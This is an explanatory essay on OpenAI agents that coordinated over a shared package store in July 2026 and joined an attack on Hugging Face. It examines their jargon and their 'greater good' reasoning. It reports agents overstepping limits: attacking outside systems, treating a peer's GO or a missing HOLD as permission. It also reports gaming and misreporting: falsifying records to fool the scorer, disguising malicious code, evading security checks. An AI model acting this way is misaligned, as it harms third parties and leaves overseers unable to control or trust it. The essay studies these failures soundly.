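# Jargon and "greater good" reasoning among AI agents: training data or strategy?

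## What the question asks, and the ideas it needs

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. When many agents work at the same time and can write to one another, their messages sometimes fill with jargon, words and abbreviations with meanings only the group knows. Some agents also justify risky or forbidden acts on the grounds that the other agents will benefit.

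The best-documented case dates from July 2026, when roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks, and meant to keep apart, found a shared place to leave messages. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked into it together with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the first message that an agent left for others on the main board read:

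`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

Most of this has a simple explanation. HELP and SEEK_IDEA are plain English. PHASEONE comes from the name of the program the agent had to attack, and ARV010841 is the label of the flaw it had to use. NO_CONSUMER stands for the conclusion that no other part of the program uses the faulty code's output, so the task has no solution of the intended kind. The tool agents used to read the board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so a name beginning with zz appeared near the top. METR thinks the agent may have taken the letters from an entry called "zzhacked" that it had already seen.

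A message like this raises the questions of where its words come from and whether the reason an agent gives for an action explains why it acted. Here the agent gave a modest reason, that it was stuck and wanted ideas. But within days, some agents were running experiments that put their own tasks at risk, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some cited the needs of the group.

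Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, drew on twenty years of work on how groups come to share words, and argued that the agents' conventions helped them organise once the attack had taken hold but did not cause it. If so, even a complete history of the vocabulary would leave open why the agents did what they did.

### From language model to agent

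A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model writes by repeating this step, with one token picked and added to the text each time. To turn the model into an agent, a developer wraps it in an ordinary program that supplies a task and a list of tools. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the end of the text, and the model writes again. This cycle ends when the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. The text available to the model at any moment is its context, which is its only record of the run apart from notes saved in files.

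An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and context. A developer can start thousands of instances of one model at once. They have the same habits because they share every parameter (the numbers learned in training), but they begin with different information because their contexts are separate.

Training sets the parameters in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the procedure adjusts the parameters to lower the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Each term is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. To predict well, the model has to learn vocabulary, grammar and the styles of different kinds of writing, such as bug reports, radio calls, meeting minutes and war stories. Such text contains many examples of telegraphic English and of speeches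 about sacrificing oneself for the team.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and works on the model's own output. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer gives each attempt a reward R, and training makes the tokens of better-than-usual attempts more likely. In the simplest version, each attempt shifts the parameters in proportion to (R − b) ∇ log p(attempt), where b is the average reward and the gradient ∇ log p points in the direction that makes the attempt more probable. This expression has no term for readability. If the scorer checks only the result, a clear sentence and a garbled one that lead to the same result earn the same reward, and a phrase that appears in successful attempts can become more common even if it didn't contribute to their success.

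The same applies to conduct. A model gets the reward even if it earns it in a way its designers did not intend. This is usually called reward hacking, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls it a common problem in training and evaluations. The report adds that persistence, a valuable trait in a model, can amplify misalignment, the gap between what a model does and what its developers want.

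RL deserves particular attention in the July case. OpenAI wrote that in May and June 2026 it began RL runs for several research models, one of which later drove the attack on Hugging Face. It also wrote that in some fraction of its samples it enables features that let a model delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate with one another. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, suspected from OpenAI's timeline that training was the key to what went wrong. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

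Before it acts or answers, a model of this kind writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought. This is unusually good evidence because other agents ordinarily see only what an agent posts. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes some 18,000 posts that OpenAI's agents left on an old German-language wiki. It is based on the posts alone, and concedes that the chains of thought would probably reveal much more about motive and strategy. For July, METR had both the messages and about 1,300 transcripts with the reasoning intact.

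Still, a chain of thought is text the model generates, and a reason stated there before an act may not have caused it, as with people's stated reasons. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which should reduce the pressure on a model to write reasoning that looks good to a scorer. Training can affect the reasoning indirectly even so, because rewarding an answer also makes the reasoning that led to it more likely.

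### How separate instances come to read one another

Two instances are not isolated if they can both write to and read from any common place, such as a file store or a web page. A sentence from one can then appear in the output of a command that the other runs, and so enter that instance's context, next to the task instructions, as more text to continue from. In July 2026 the common place was a store of software packages that the agents shared. METR points out that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions, and one researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases.

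METR notes that the first message looks hard to understand on its own, yet agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately. Access alone does not explain this. METR's tentative explanation is that the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks, so each already had most of the missing background. Notes between two engineers on the same shift can be hard for outsiders to follow for the same reason. If METR's explanation is right, a message can be hard for people to understand but clear to agents without any agent having tried to make it so.

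### Why "training data or strategy" is not a clean choice

In a broad sense, everything a model writes comes from training, because training set every parameter. Saying "it comes from the training data" is informative only if it means that the particular expression, or script for behaving, was already in the training text. Even then, it explains only where the expression or script came from.

Agents on the board used HOLD to tell others to leave a shared resource alone. People have long used this ordinary English word the same way, but on the board it took on a narrower use, tied to particular files and owners. It became a convention, which is a way of speaking or acting that members of a group follow because they expect the others to follow it. It also worked at least some of the time. METR found that in many cases agents followed such conventions in reasonable ways, and that in others the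 system broke down into conflict. HOLD was inherited, put to a new use and useful for coordination, so evidence for any one of these is not evidence against the other two.

"Strategy" is also ambiguous. It can mean three things, and people who argue about whether agents write strategically often mean different ones.

"Strategy" may mean only that the wording helps a group coordinate, regardless of the agents' reasoning or whether anyone planned it. Baronchelli describes how shared vocabularies can form with no leader and no initial plan. Each encounter changes what its participants are likely to say next, until one option becomes familiar to everyone. To establish strategy in this thin sense, a researcher needs to let some groups of agents use the shorthand, make others write the same content in plain sentences, and compare how well the groups do.

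A stronger claim is that an agent chooses the wording because it will help the group coordinate. "Chooses" can mean just that the model's reasoning compares ways of putting something and the message follows the comparison. The agent behind the first message wrote in its chain of thought, "Could communicate via cache names!" That is good evidence that it chose the channel and meant others to read the result, but it isn't evidence about the abbreviations. A better example is an agent that found the board's top level too crowded. In METR's paraphrase, it observed that asking others to post inside a separate directory was not the existing convention, and considered introducing a new one. It then created an inbox and told the others how to use it. Here the reasoning is about the convention itself. However, the chains of thought that METR quotes are often just as clipped as the messages ("Need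 decide", "Team asks test"), and no other agent was reading those, so a wish to be understood by peers can hardly be the whole explanation for the clipped grammar.

Finally, "strategy" may mean that an agent chooses wording to hide its meaning from people. This is the most alarming reading, and it needs the most evidence. Unreadability alone is not evidence, since all jargon is by definition hard for outsiders. Better evidence would be an agent's reasoning that it chose an obscure phrase because of human readers, or wording that becomes obscure when people are watching and clearer when they are not. METR searched its transcripts for reasoning about evading detection by humans and found it only rarely and in weak forms. The search relied on AI agents whose judgement METR calls unreliable, so it could have missed a handful of stronger cases. Still, the clearest deceptions METR lists involved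 no jargon. In those cases, agents described malicious material in bland, readable English, which is probably less likely to attract notice than strange wording.

Baronchelli is similarly cautious about Emergence World, an experiment that followed small populations of agents over days and weeks. Local expressions spread among the agents without instruction or reward, but he writes that nobody has shown that the agents deliberately hid their conversations.

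None of the three senses of "strategy" requires agents to have aims of their own. OpenAI denies that the agents had any. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* (2026), the company's position is that the agents were aggressively pursuing the challenges they had received and treated restrictions as obstacles. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the answer, but even if its denial is true, an agent could satisfy the more demanding senses of "strategy" while serving a goal that somebody else set.

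### Whose phrase is "the greater good"?

Greater-good reasoning means justifying an act by its benefit to a group, even though the act harms the agent or breaks a rule. The term is an observer's label, and METR uses a similar phrase when it describes experiments "for the good of the group". The agents it quotes use the words "collective", "peers" and "sacrifice", but not always to express the same idea. "We should obey collective" expresses deference. "Task impossible, peers doing it" justifies an act by what other agents are doing, without indicating whether anyone benefits. "Sacrifice rational" comes right after an agent estimates that its own prospects were already close to worthless, so it had little to lose. METR's paraphrases also contain the word "altruistic", but they aren't evidence that an agent used it.

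Observers have used much more dramatic language than the agents did. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) announced that the agents "sacrificed their own". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told the story as a succession of civilizations. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objected that such language distracts from the failures of the people at OpenAI, and that the agents' words are not evidence that they felt anything or understood what death is. Her column gives one of Patel's quotations from an agent as "Emotional check… gut says… sacrifice." In METR's fuller text, the agent's gut feeling is the opposite, against throwing away the remaining budget, and its reasons for going ahead are "continuity and fairness". Olson's objection holds either way, but a reader of the short version would misunderstand even the agent's stated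 reasons.

### Four explanations

Four explanations are on offer, and each can apply to the words, to the reasons, or to both.

1. Inherited text: the agents reproduce expressions, clipped styles and stories of self-sacrifice that they learned from human writing in pretraining.
2. Reinforcement learning: later training rewarded results, and in doing so made terse wording, persistence and cooperation with other agents more likely, whether or not anyone intended it.
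3. Conventions formed between agents: terms and norms arise and spread on the spot, because each agent reads what the others wrote and gains by matching it.
4. Deliberate strategy: agents select words or arguments for their effect on a reader, whether to coordinate other agents, to persuade them or to keep people from understanding.

These explanations can all apply to the same message. Pretraining may supply the word "sacrifice", RL may have strengthened a readiness to help other agents, the board may have given the word its local meaning, and an agent looking for volunteers may then use it because it persuades. An agent's words and actions can also have different explanations. It might take its vocabulary from the board and its willingness to help from training, or repeat a noble reason from a neighbour's message while doing what it would have done anyway.

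## How OpenAI's agents wrote to one another in July 2026

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 computer-security tasks. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. METR reports that the people who built the test estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved this way. Agents mostly used the message board to discuss tasks they were stuck on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed there were among 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved.

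Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents shared a software package store named Artifactory, where they could create directories and list those created by others. They used it as a message board by writing each message as the name of a new directory, which any agent that listed the store could see. Between July 8 and July 13, agents sent over 70,000 messages and files this way. At the height of the attack on Hugging Face, roughly 60% of the traffic was about the attack.

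Agents had used the store for notes before. OpenAI reports that on May 12, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note reading "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" When OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July, it erased the board that had grown out of such notes. On July 8 agents started again, writing their messages in directory names instead of text files. The May note is also terse, but it has spaces, punctuation and lower-case letters, and an outsider can understand it. One note is weak evidence, but it suggests that much of the strange look of the July messages comes from agents having to write them as directory names.

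### How METR read the board

Most of what is public about these messages comes from METR's investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. They began with transcripts that OpenAI had selected, about 80 at first and later about 285, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied all 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for the board's address. To check the coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the writer of each. They found the exact command that posted the message for 93 and the probable writer for six more.

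The messages came from a copy of the store with about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million entries begin with zz, and most of these are file fragments.

Nobody could read all this in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR warns that these analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. OpenAI also limited the investigators to thirty verbatim extracts of agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. Counts of messages are therefore more reliable than claims about what agents were thinking.

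The investigators misread some of the jargon. Until their third visit, they thought PHASEONE, which was part of an agent's name, referred to a phase of some large project. In another message, one agent asked others to find a way to "BIND_FORGE", and METR says it does not know what this means.

### What a directory name has to carry

A directory name is short, and it has no separate field for a sender, a recipient or a subject. Agents had to put all of that into the text. When a newcomer with the same task as the board's founder, PHASEONE10841, introduced itself on the morning of July 9, its message began:

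`zzASK_PHASEONE[big]_TO_PHASEONE10841_OS0829_EXACT_DUP_NEW`

The square brackets mark where OpenAI removed part of the newcomer's name. ASK marks the message as a question, and the sender and recipient follow. METR does not explain OS0829, but it looks like the time of day, because another agent's announcement carries OS2113 and METR dates the mailbox it announced to 21:13. EXACT_DUP is short for "exact duplicate", the board's term for an agent with the same task. The newcomer then asks for the founder's notes, mentions a large remaining budget, and promises to credit the founder. The message ends with a heading for the reply, `zzANSWER_PHASEONE[big]`, so that the newcomer could find the answer by searching for its own name.

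The messages are in compressed English with a fixed layout, much like a telegram or an email header. The "zz" prefix moved them up the list and made them easy to find in a store where nearly 95% of entries were something else.

The channel doesn't fully explain the style, however. About five hours before the founder's call for help, other agents had started a smaller board in a different part of the store. One of their messages read `FLAC38347-39800-WE-ALL-SEEK-CATFLAG-SEED-ORACLE`. It has hyphens where the main board used underscores, and no zz, but the same capitals and clipped grammar. According to METR, the founder of the main board didn't know about the smaller one. If this message came first, the two groups arrived at the capitals and grammar separately, which would suggest that the agents had something in common before they met. But METR cannot date the message, and the agent that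 wrote it may have picked up the style from the main board.

The agents also kept words they could have cut, including "please", "congrats", "thanks" and "goodluck", which carry no technical information. An agent that cared only about length would have dropped these words, and so would one trying to write in code.

The style also seems to have shifted. The examples METR prints from the first day are almost entirely in capitals. From the evening of July 9, many are in lower case with capitals for the important words, as in "firstflagPOISONED so NO scoring value loss". METR did not measure this shift, and the few dozen examples it prints may not be typical.

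Agents had to send anything long as a file. An agent would encode the file as text, cut it into hundreds or thousands of pieces and post each piece as a separate directory name. These pieces account for most of the store's zz entries, and they look like gibberish to a person scrolling through it for the same reason that an email attachment does in raw form. The investigators decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified.

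METR sorted the remaining messages with simple text patterns, based mostly on the word after zz. Between July 7 and 13 it counted 37,386 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,261 questions and requests, 6,716 results, 3,810 messages that coordinated work and 3,115 automated logs. Information and ideas make up a little over half of the total, but the category is broad and includes answers, alerts, greetings and apologies. The coordination figure is probably too low, because it covers messages that open with a word such as HOLD or PLAN, and agents often put HOLD in the middle of a message about something else. The openings had become regular enough for this crude method to sort some 70,000 messages.

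### The vocabulary

Some words on the board had a local meaning that a newcomer would have to work out. METR explains some of these meanings, and readers have to infer the others from how agents used the words.

| Word | Meaning on the board | Basis for this reading |
|---|---|---|
| poisoned | Having seen the flag by a route the task did not allow | METR explains it |
| causal | Of the scorer: checking how an agent got the flag as well as whether it had it | METR explains it |
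| oracle | Information gained from an experiment, usually about the scoring | METR's tentative reading of one message |
| lane | One share of a larger job | Agents' use |
| owner | The agent responsible for a shared file or project | Agents' use |
| HOLD | Wait, or leave this alone | Agents' use |
| VETO | An objection that blocks a proposal | Agents' use |
| GO | Permission from another agent to proceed | Agents' use |
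| RESETWATCH | Reports on restarts of the agents' virtual computers | METR traces it to one agent |

Agents called one another "poisoned" if they had already seen the flag for their task. Within hours of the founder's first message, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly, so they sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. According to METR, any of these agents could have received full marks just by submitting the flag. Hundreds of them instead spent days looking for ways around the supposed handicap.

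The same word could also mean something else, so agents had to tell from context which meaning applied. When one agent expected a wave of restarts, it told the agents working on the shared store to `PREPARE_POISON`. It seems to have meant that they should plant altered programs there in advance, which is close to what poisoning a store means in computer security.

RESETWATCH is the only entry in the table that METR describes as coined. The agents' virtual computers sometimes crashed and came back in an earlier state. An agent then lost its memory of recent work, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent was puzzled to find messages it did not remember sending. An agent named MIFF46393 first used RESETWATCH in a message about one of these restarts. Later another agent, NEWSIG, built an automatic monitor that posted regular updates to a directory with RESETWATCH in its name. By July 13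 the board held 1,547 automated logs about restarts. Anyone who knows what a reset is can guess what a reset watch does.

### How the mailbox caught on

By the evening of July 9, the list of top-level messages had grown to 14 megabytes, and agents had to fetch all of it to find the few that concerned them. An agent named AIC71C made a directory called `zzMAILBOX_AIC71C_RESET`, announced it on the board and asked another agent to put a result inside, but no agent ever did.

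About five hours later, 23619E ran into the same problem and created `zzINBOX23619E`. It remarked in its reasoning that it was departing from the existing convention. METR believes that 23619E had the idea independently of AIC71C. Its use of INBOX rather than MAILBOX is consistent with that view but doesn't prove it.

A few minutes later, 23619E tried to leave a reply in the inbox of 23619B, an agent that seems to have had the same task. 23619B had no inbox, since almost nobody had heard of 23619E's idea, so 23619E posted an ordinary top-level message instead. About five hours later, 23619B left a message in 23619E's inbox. By July 11 that inbox held 12 entries, some of them 23619E's own status reports, and 23619B had made an inbox too.

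Eight hours after 23619E's invention, an inbox named `zzINBOX_H3BLOSC` appeared. Seven minutes later, another agent looked inside it, reasoned that its own inbox would be less work to read than the whole board, and made one on the same pattern. That inbox later collected 124 entries. METR's search found no earlier case of an agent clearly copying the idea rather than reinventing it. By July 13, METR counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes.

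Two copies of one model that face the same problem may well come up with the same solution, so shared language on the board does not prove that one agent learned it from another. To show that a convention spread, an investigator needs a record of an agent looking at an example and deciding to follow it, as in the seven-minute case. An agent can also mistake imitation for independent invention. Three hours after the founder's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, largely because newcomers saw the format and took it up at once. In METR's paraphrase, the founder concluded that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously, although it had started the practice and others had copied it.

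### Holds, vetoes and permission

The agents began using HOLD, VETO, GO and "owner" because many of them were changing the same files. One team kept an altered program in the shared store, and only its owner, whom the team called B, was supposed to write to it. The program disappeared, and B didn't answer. Another member, D, had a spare copy and weighed the rule against its purpose, asking, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" D recalled that a colleague in a similar position had waited before stepping in, and decided to do the same. It announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the program. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over.

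VETO could also stop an agent. One agent had found a way to send email from a computer it had no right to use, and it considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO" because the email might amount to social engineering, or manipulating a person. Another agent vetoed it. The first agent reasoned, "Clear VETO, do not email", and seems to have complied, according to METR.

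In other cases the procedure gave the other agents no real chance to object. One agent posted a higher-stakes proposal to the board and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, but it allowed only about 40 seconds. An agent sees new messages only when it runs a command to read them, and most were busy with something else. The agent noted in its reasoning that nobody had vetoed the proposal and went ahead as if the others had agreed.

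Another agent found access details for an outside service, checked for HOLDs and found none. In METR's paraphrase, it concluded that it was free to see what the details would open. Agents had invented HOLDs to avoid getting in one another's way, but this agent treated the absence of one as permission, which the board had no authority to give.

GO could have the same effect. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then wrote GO and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent's next thought was "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and it continued. The agent that wrote GO had no more right to give permission than the one that received it. It is hard to tell from one case whether the word changed the first agent's mind or only gave it an excuse, but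 in its reasoning the agent treated a peer's message as authorisation.

Agents also ignored one another. One reported that many agents were violating a hold that it intended to keep observing. Another complained that a peer kept flooding a shared queue and had "ignored our pause requests". A third found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and suspected that whoever did it was reckless or malicious. None of them could enforce anything, so a HOLD worked only if the agents who read it chose to respect it.

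Anyone could post under any name, which also caused confusion. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another by confusing their handles, and that this had set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically. Each signer published a key, which readers could use to check that later messages came from the key's holder. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

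### Messages with too little context

METR suggests that instances of the same model share most of the background they need. This is plausible, but the board offers only rough evidence for it. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest on OpenAI's internal research model, which METR calls HPIM, and both groups used the board. METR gives no figures on whether Sol agents misread HPIM agents' messages more often than other HPIM agents did. Such figures would help show whether sharing a model matters or whether working on similar tasks is enough.

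The investigators' experience of sorting messages by project suggests that the agents' jargon came from their tasks. They found single messages hard to understand without the context the agents had when writing and reading them. They therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol to collect that context from the transcripts, and gave it to another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to do the sorting. Although these are related models, METR did not rely on them to work out the meaning from the wording alone.

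Agents did not always understand one another. One agent asked LIBRAW42535 to share an attack technique that it thought LIBRAW42535 had claimed to have. LIBRAW42535 replied that its technique was for a different program and asked for several details before it could help. Some apparent cases of instant understanding may have been lucky guesses that nobody had reason to correct. METR based its observation on how agents seemed to react and did not test what they had understood.

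### Did agents choose words to keep people out?

The finding that agents rarely reasoned about evading people is based on three searches, two of which covered every transcript METR had at the time. OpenAI's review also found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

The result is more informative because the agents often wrote about deception. At least 20% of them expressed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and in the cases METR saw, the purpose was always to fool the automated scorer. Agents also frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks, and in a few cases they disguised text so that a program would not reject it. Since they were evidently willing to write down plans to deceive a machine, some plans to deceive people should have turned up in the same transcripts if such plans had been common.

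The analysis agents' unreliability matters for these searches, though. When one agent gave malicious code a harmless-sounding description, the analysis agent that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the move.

The closest thing to secrecy in METR's account is an agent that considered not posting a method, "to avoid swarm and service patch". It worried that too many agents would use the method and that somebody would then close the gap. METR thinks it may have had human intervention in mind. The agent considered staying silent, but not wording the method so that only other agents would understand it. Another agent described the board as "a covert mailbox among agents" when it found the channel, so some agents did regard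 it as hidden. Yet the messages there are mostly English words. When agents turned to cryptography on July 13, they used it to prove who had written a message and left the text open for anyone to read.

METR's list of file types includes 28 files in the format that OpenSSL, a common encryption tool, uses for password-encrypted data, so some agents did keep the contents of some files from some readers. Those readers may have been other agents, since the board was open to all of them. METR does not discuss these files.

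METR reports no case in which an agent chose an abbreviation or a piece of jargon because people would not understand it. However, METR ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving humans, helping peers and tampering with records, and none targeted agents' reasons for choosing particular words. All twelve searches could have missed an agent that deliberated about its vocabulary without mentioning detection.

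## What those agents said about sacrifice and the group

When agents on the board wrote about sacrifice, they meant giving up their own chance of passing a security task, and sometimes the rest of their running time, so that other agents could learn something. METR calls a test that carries these risks a self-risking experiment. The agents' reasoning that METR quotes is mostly about losing the pass and the unspent budget.

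### Why the group wanted volunteers

No agent could find out alone how the scorer worked, because the scorer ran only after an agent submitted its answer, and submitting ended the agent's run. With a message board, an agent could leave behind a small program that would report to the others during scoring. The agent would never see the report itself, and if the program malfunctioned, it could spoil the scoring and make the agent fail the task. One agent weighed these points and concluded, "So diagnostics not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add."

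Agents also wanted to know what would happen if a target, the program an agent had to attack, stopped working. They had built easier versions of many targets and hoped the system would load one as a replacement. To test this, an agent had to disable its own target, and if no replacement appeared, it would have nothing left to attack and would almost certainly fail. Other agents risked their runs by trying to cause restarts or alter the record of their own commands.

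Some runs do seem to have ended this way. On July 9 an agent called 62370 urged another, 53927, to try to cause a restart, while acknowledging that this would risk the little budget it had left. 53927 agreed and promised to report back, but its transcript stops right after the experiment. Within about ten minutes the others were posting warnings such as `DO_NOT_DUPLICATE_ANYONE_TEST`. That evening another agent called off a different series of tests because the volunteers had all gone silent. METR counted seven agents that stopped running in the five minutes before that warning. No other five-minute stretch in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. METR did not confirm that the tests were the cause.

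At first, agents volunteered. After agent 49903 suggested the scoring experiments, several agents near the end of their budgets tried them on the morning of July 9, and a few got a signal back to the board. Interest faded until PHASEONE[big], the newcomer that had asked the founder for its notes, made the project a priority. PHASEONE[big] had become the board's main organiser, and METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. It put a series of agents in charge of the experiments and told them to recruit others that were running out of budget.

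The agents recruited on July 10 learned nothing. Early on July 11, a recruit named URI23816B, using suggestions and files from at least a dozen agents, sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. METR says a single agent of similar ability probably could not have found out what the agents learned this way, even with a very long run.

### Three agents consider the request

KAM1196A first promised to try disabling its target, reasoning: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Later it tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent, ARVO36861B, then told KAM1196A that it was "firstflagPOISONED" and so had no score left to lose, said the result would save hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". The message also seems to ask KAM1196A to submit a deliberately wrong answer in place of the flag it already knew. METR pieced the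 message together from two fragments and is not sure the text is fully accurate.

While it waited, KAM1196A reconsidered the decision in the passage that Olson's column shortened. Its gut feeling was against the step, but it counted "continuity and fairness" in favor. It also noted that the step was irreversible, that the result had high value to many others, and that seeing the flag early had already lowered its own prospects. It concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice", and decided to keep its promise.

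The argument here mixes two kinds of reason. "Expected aggregate" is a claim about totals, and it would fail if the experiment were unlikely to help anyone. A promise is a reason to go ahead even if the totals come out slightly worse. ARVO36861B had appealed to both, so it is hard to say which one moved KAM1196A, or whether the pressure itself did. METR could not establish whether the experiment took place. It credits KAM1196A with a technical advance on the morning of July 11 but gives no date for this exchange, so the advance doesn't show that the experiment took place.

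EARLY[big] had much more running time left when other agents recruited it for an ambitious scoring experiment that drew on URI23816B's findings. It too was poisoned, but it still doubted that ending its run early was worthwhile: "sacrificing now yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance?" The others answered with `GO` and `SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW`. EARLY[big] then agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

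The agent's budget and poisoned state were the same before and after that exchange. The only new element in METR's account is that other agents told it to go ahead. It then lowered its estimate of its own prospects to "maybe already near zero". The low estimate may have persuaded it, or the agent may have used it to justify what the others wanted. Whether such reasons drive actions at all is a separate question. METR found this case late and does not know how the experiment went.

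In another case, the agent giving permission set a condition: `SACRIFICE__YES_if_you_accept_permadeath`. "Permadeath" is a video-game term for a character's permanent death. The agent that received this message also believed it was poisoned. It reasoned, "For our own, no way fix", noted that the team was asking for the test, and decided to run it.

Agent 49903, which had come up with the scoring experiments, had a more ambitious one ready as its own submission approached, but decided against running it. It was already more than 90% confident in the evidence for the flag that the agents had worked out, so it thought the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases. It first put the risk to its own task above 10%, then a few sentences later at "maybe >20%". It concluded "Don't" and deleted its program minutes before it submitted.

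### When a sacrifice raises the total

The reasoning about "expected aggregate" can be written as a short calculation. Suppose an agent has a chance p of passing its own task. Suppose also that if it gives up that chance, what it learns will raise the chance of each of N other agents by d. The expected number of passes then falls by p and rises by N × d, so the total goes up when

N × d > p

The table shows how large d has to be for a sacrifice to break even. The values of p are invented for illustration. The smaller group is about the number of agents on the board six hours after the founder's first message, and the larger is close to the 533 that METR counted there around the start of the main attack.

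| Agent's own chance of passing | Gain needed by each of 75 others | Gain needed by each of 500 others |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 percentage points | 0.06 percentage points |
| 1% | 0.013 percentage points | 0.002 percentage points |

An agent that thinks it is poisoned believes its p is close to zero, so it gives up almost nothing by volunteering, and even a tiny benefit to the others is enough to justify it. The same is true of an agent that has almost run out of budget on a task it can't solve. If the aim was to raise the total, recruiters were right to look for such agents first.

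This also limits what the sacrifices show about the agents' concern for one another. Suppose an agent values another agent's pass at a fraction w of its own. It will volunteer when w × N × d is greater than p. If p is zero, any positive w is enough, so an agent that hardly cares about its peers acts just like one that cares a great deal. KAM1196A and EARLY[big] both said their own prospects were already poor. An agent giving up a good chance of passing would be much stronger evidence of concern. The agent that wrote "Still add" comes closest, because it was considering what would happen if its own attack worked, but it was accepting a risk rather than a certain loss.

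Agent 49903 evidently thought it still had something to lose. Its experiment carried perhaps a 20% risk of making it fail its task, so the expected loss was at most a fifth of one pass. With 75 other agents, an average gain of 0.27 percentage points in each one's chance of passing would have made up for that. If the finding mattered in only 5% of cases, it would have had to raise each agent's chance by about 5 points in those cases. That is a lot to expect from one experiment, though with 500 agents the figure drops to 0.8 points.

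But 49903 doesn't seem to have reasoned this way. In the passage METR quotes, it weighs a 20% risk against a 5% benefit and never multiplies the benefit by the number of agents who might share it. Perhaps it gave its own task more weight than theirs, or doubted that the result would help them. It may also have considered the others in reasoning that METR doesn't quote. Its percentages are rough, since its risk estimate doubled within a few lines.

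The agents who agreed to sacrifice themselves were less careful with numbers. In the passages METR quotes, none of them estimates how likely the experiment was to work or how much the result would improve anyone's chances. In its claim about saving hundreds, ARVO36861B uses a large N and treats d as if it were close to 1.

Their inputs were also badly wrong. OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, so a poisoned agent's true p was close to 1. The other agents could also have passed just by submitting the flag, so they had almost nothing to gain from learning how to fool the scorer. By the agents' own rule, a poisoned agent that gave up its run was trading a nearly certain pass for information of little use to the others.

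### Why agents said they joined the attack

Joining the attack on Hugging Face took time but did not in itself make an agent fail its task, so it was not a sacrifice in this sense. To see why agents joined, METR had AI analysis agents read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on July 11, and tag each reason those 100 agents expressed.

| Reason the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
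|---|---|
| Seeing the scorer's source code, learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts in a private dataset | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Getting its target reset | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective, or reciprocity | 21 |

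The tags overlap, with 367 assigned in total, or between three and four per agent. At least 86 agents must have had both of the two most common tags. When the analysis agent picked one main motive for each agent, it classified about 60% as wanting to understand the scorer or see its code, and about 30% as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not have time to check the tags in detail and warns that there may be errors.

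Only 21 agents mentioned helping others, which is surprising because METR's summary says that agents joined partly from a general inclination to help their peers. These can both be true if the most common tag, understanding the scorer, includes some agents that wanted to help the group. Understanding the scorer was the board's shared project, so an agent that wanted this information for everyone would get the same tag as one that wanted it only for itself.

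JAN183411, which became one of the attack's main coordinators, had both motives. It first hoped to find records of other agents' attempts at its exact task, then added that it had a large budget "and can help broader ecosystem". METR notes that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them and acted on a broad hope of finding something interesting to share.

### "Peers doing it"

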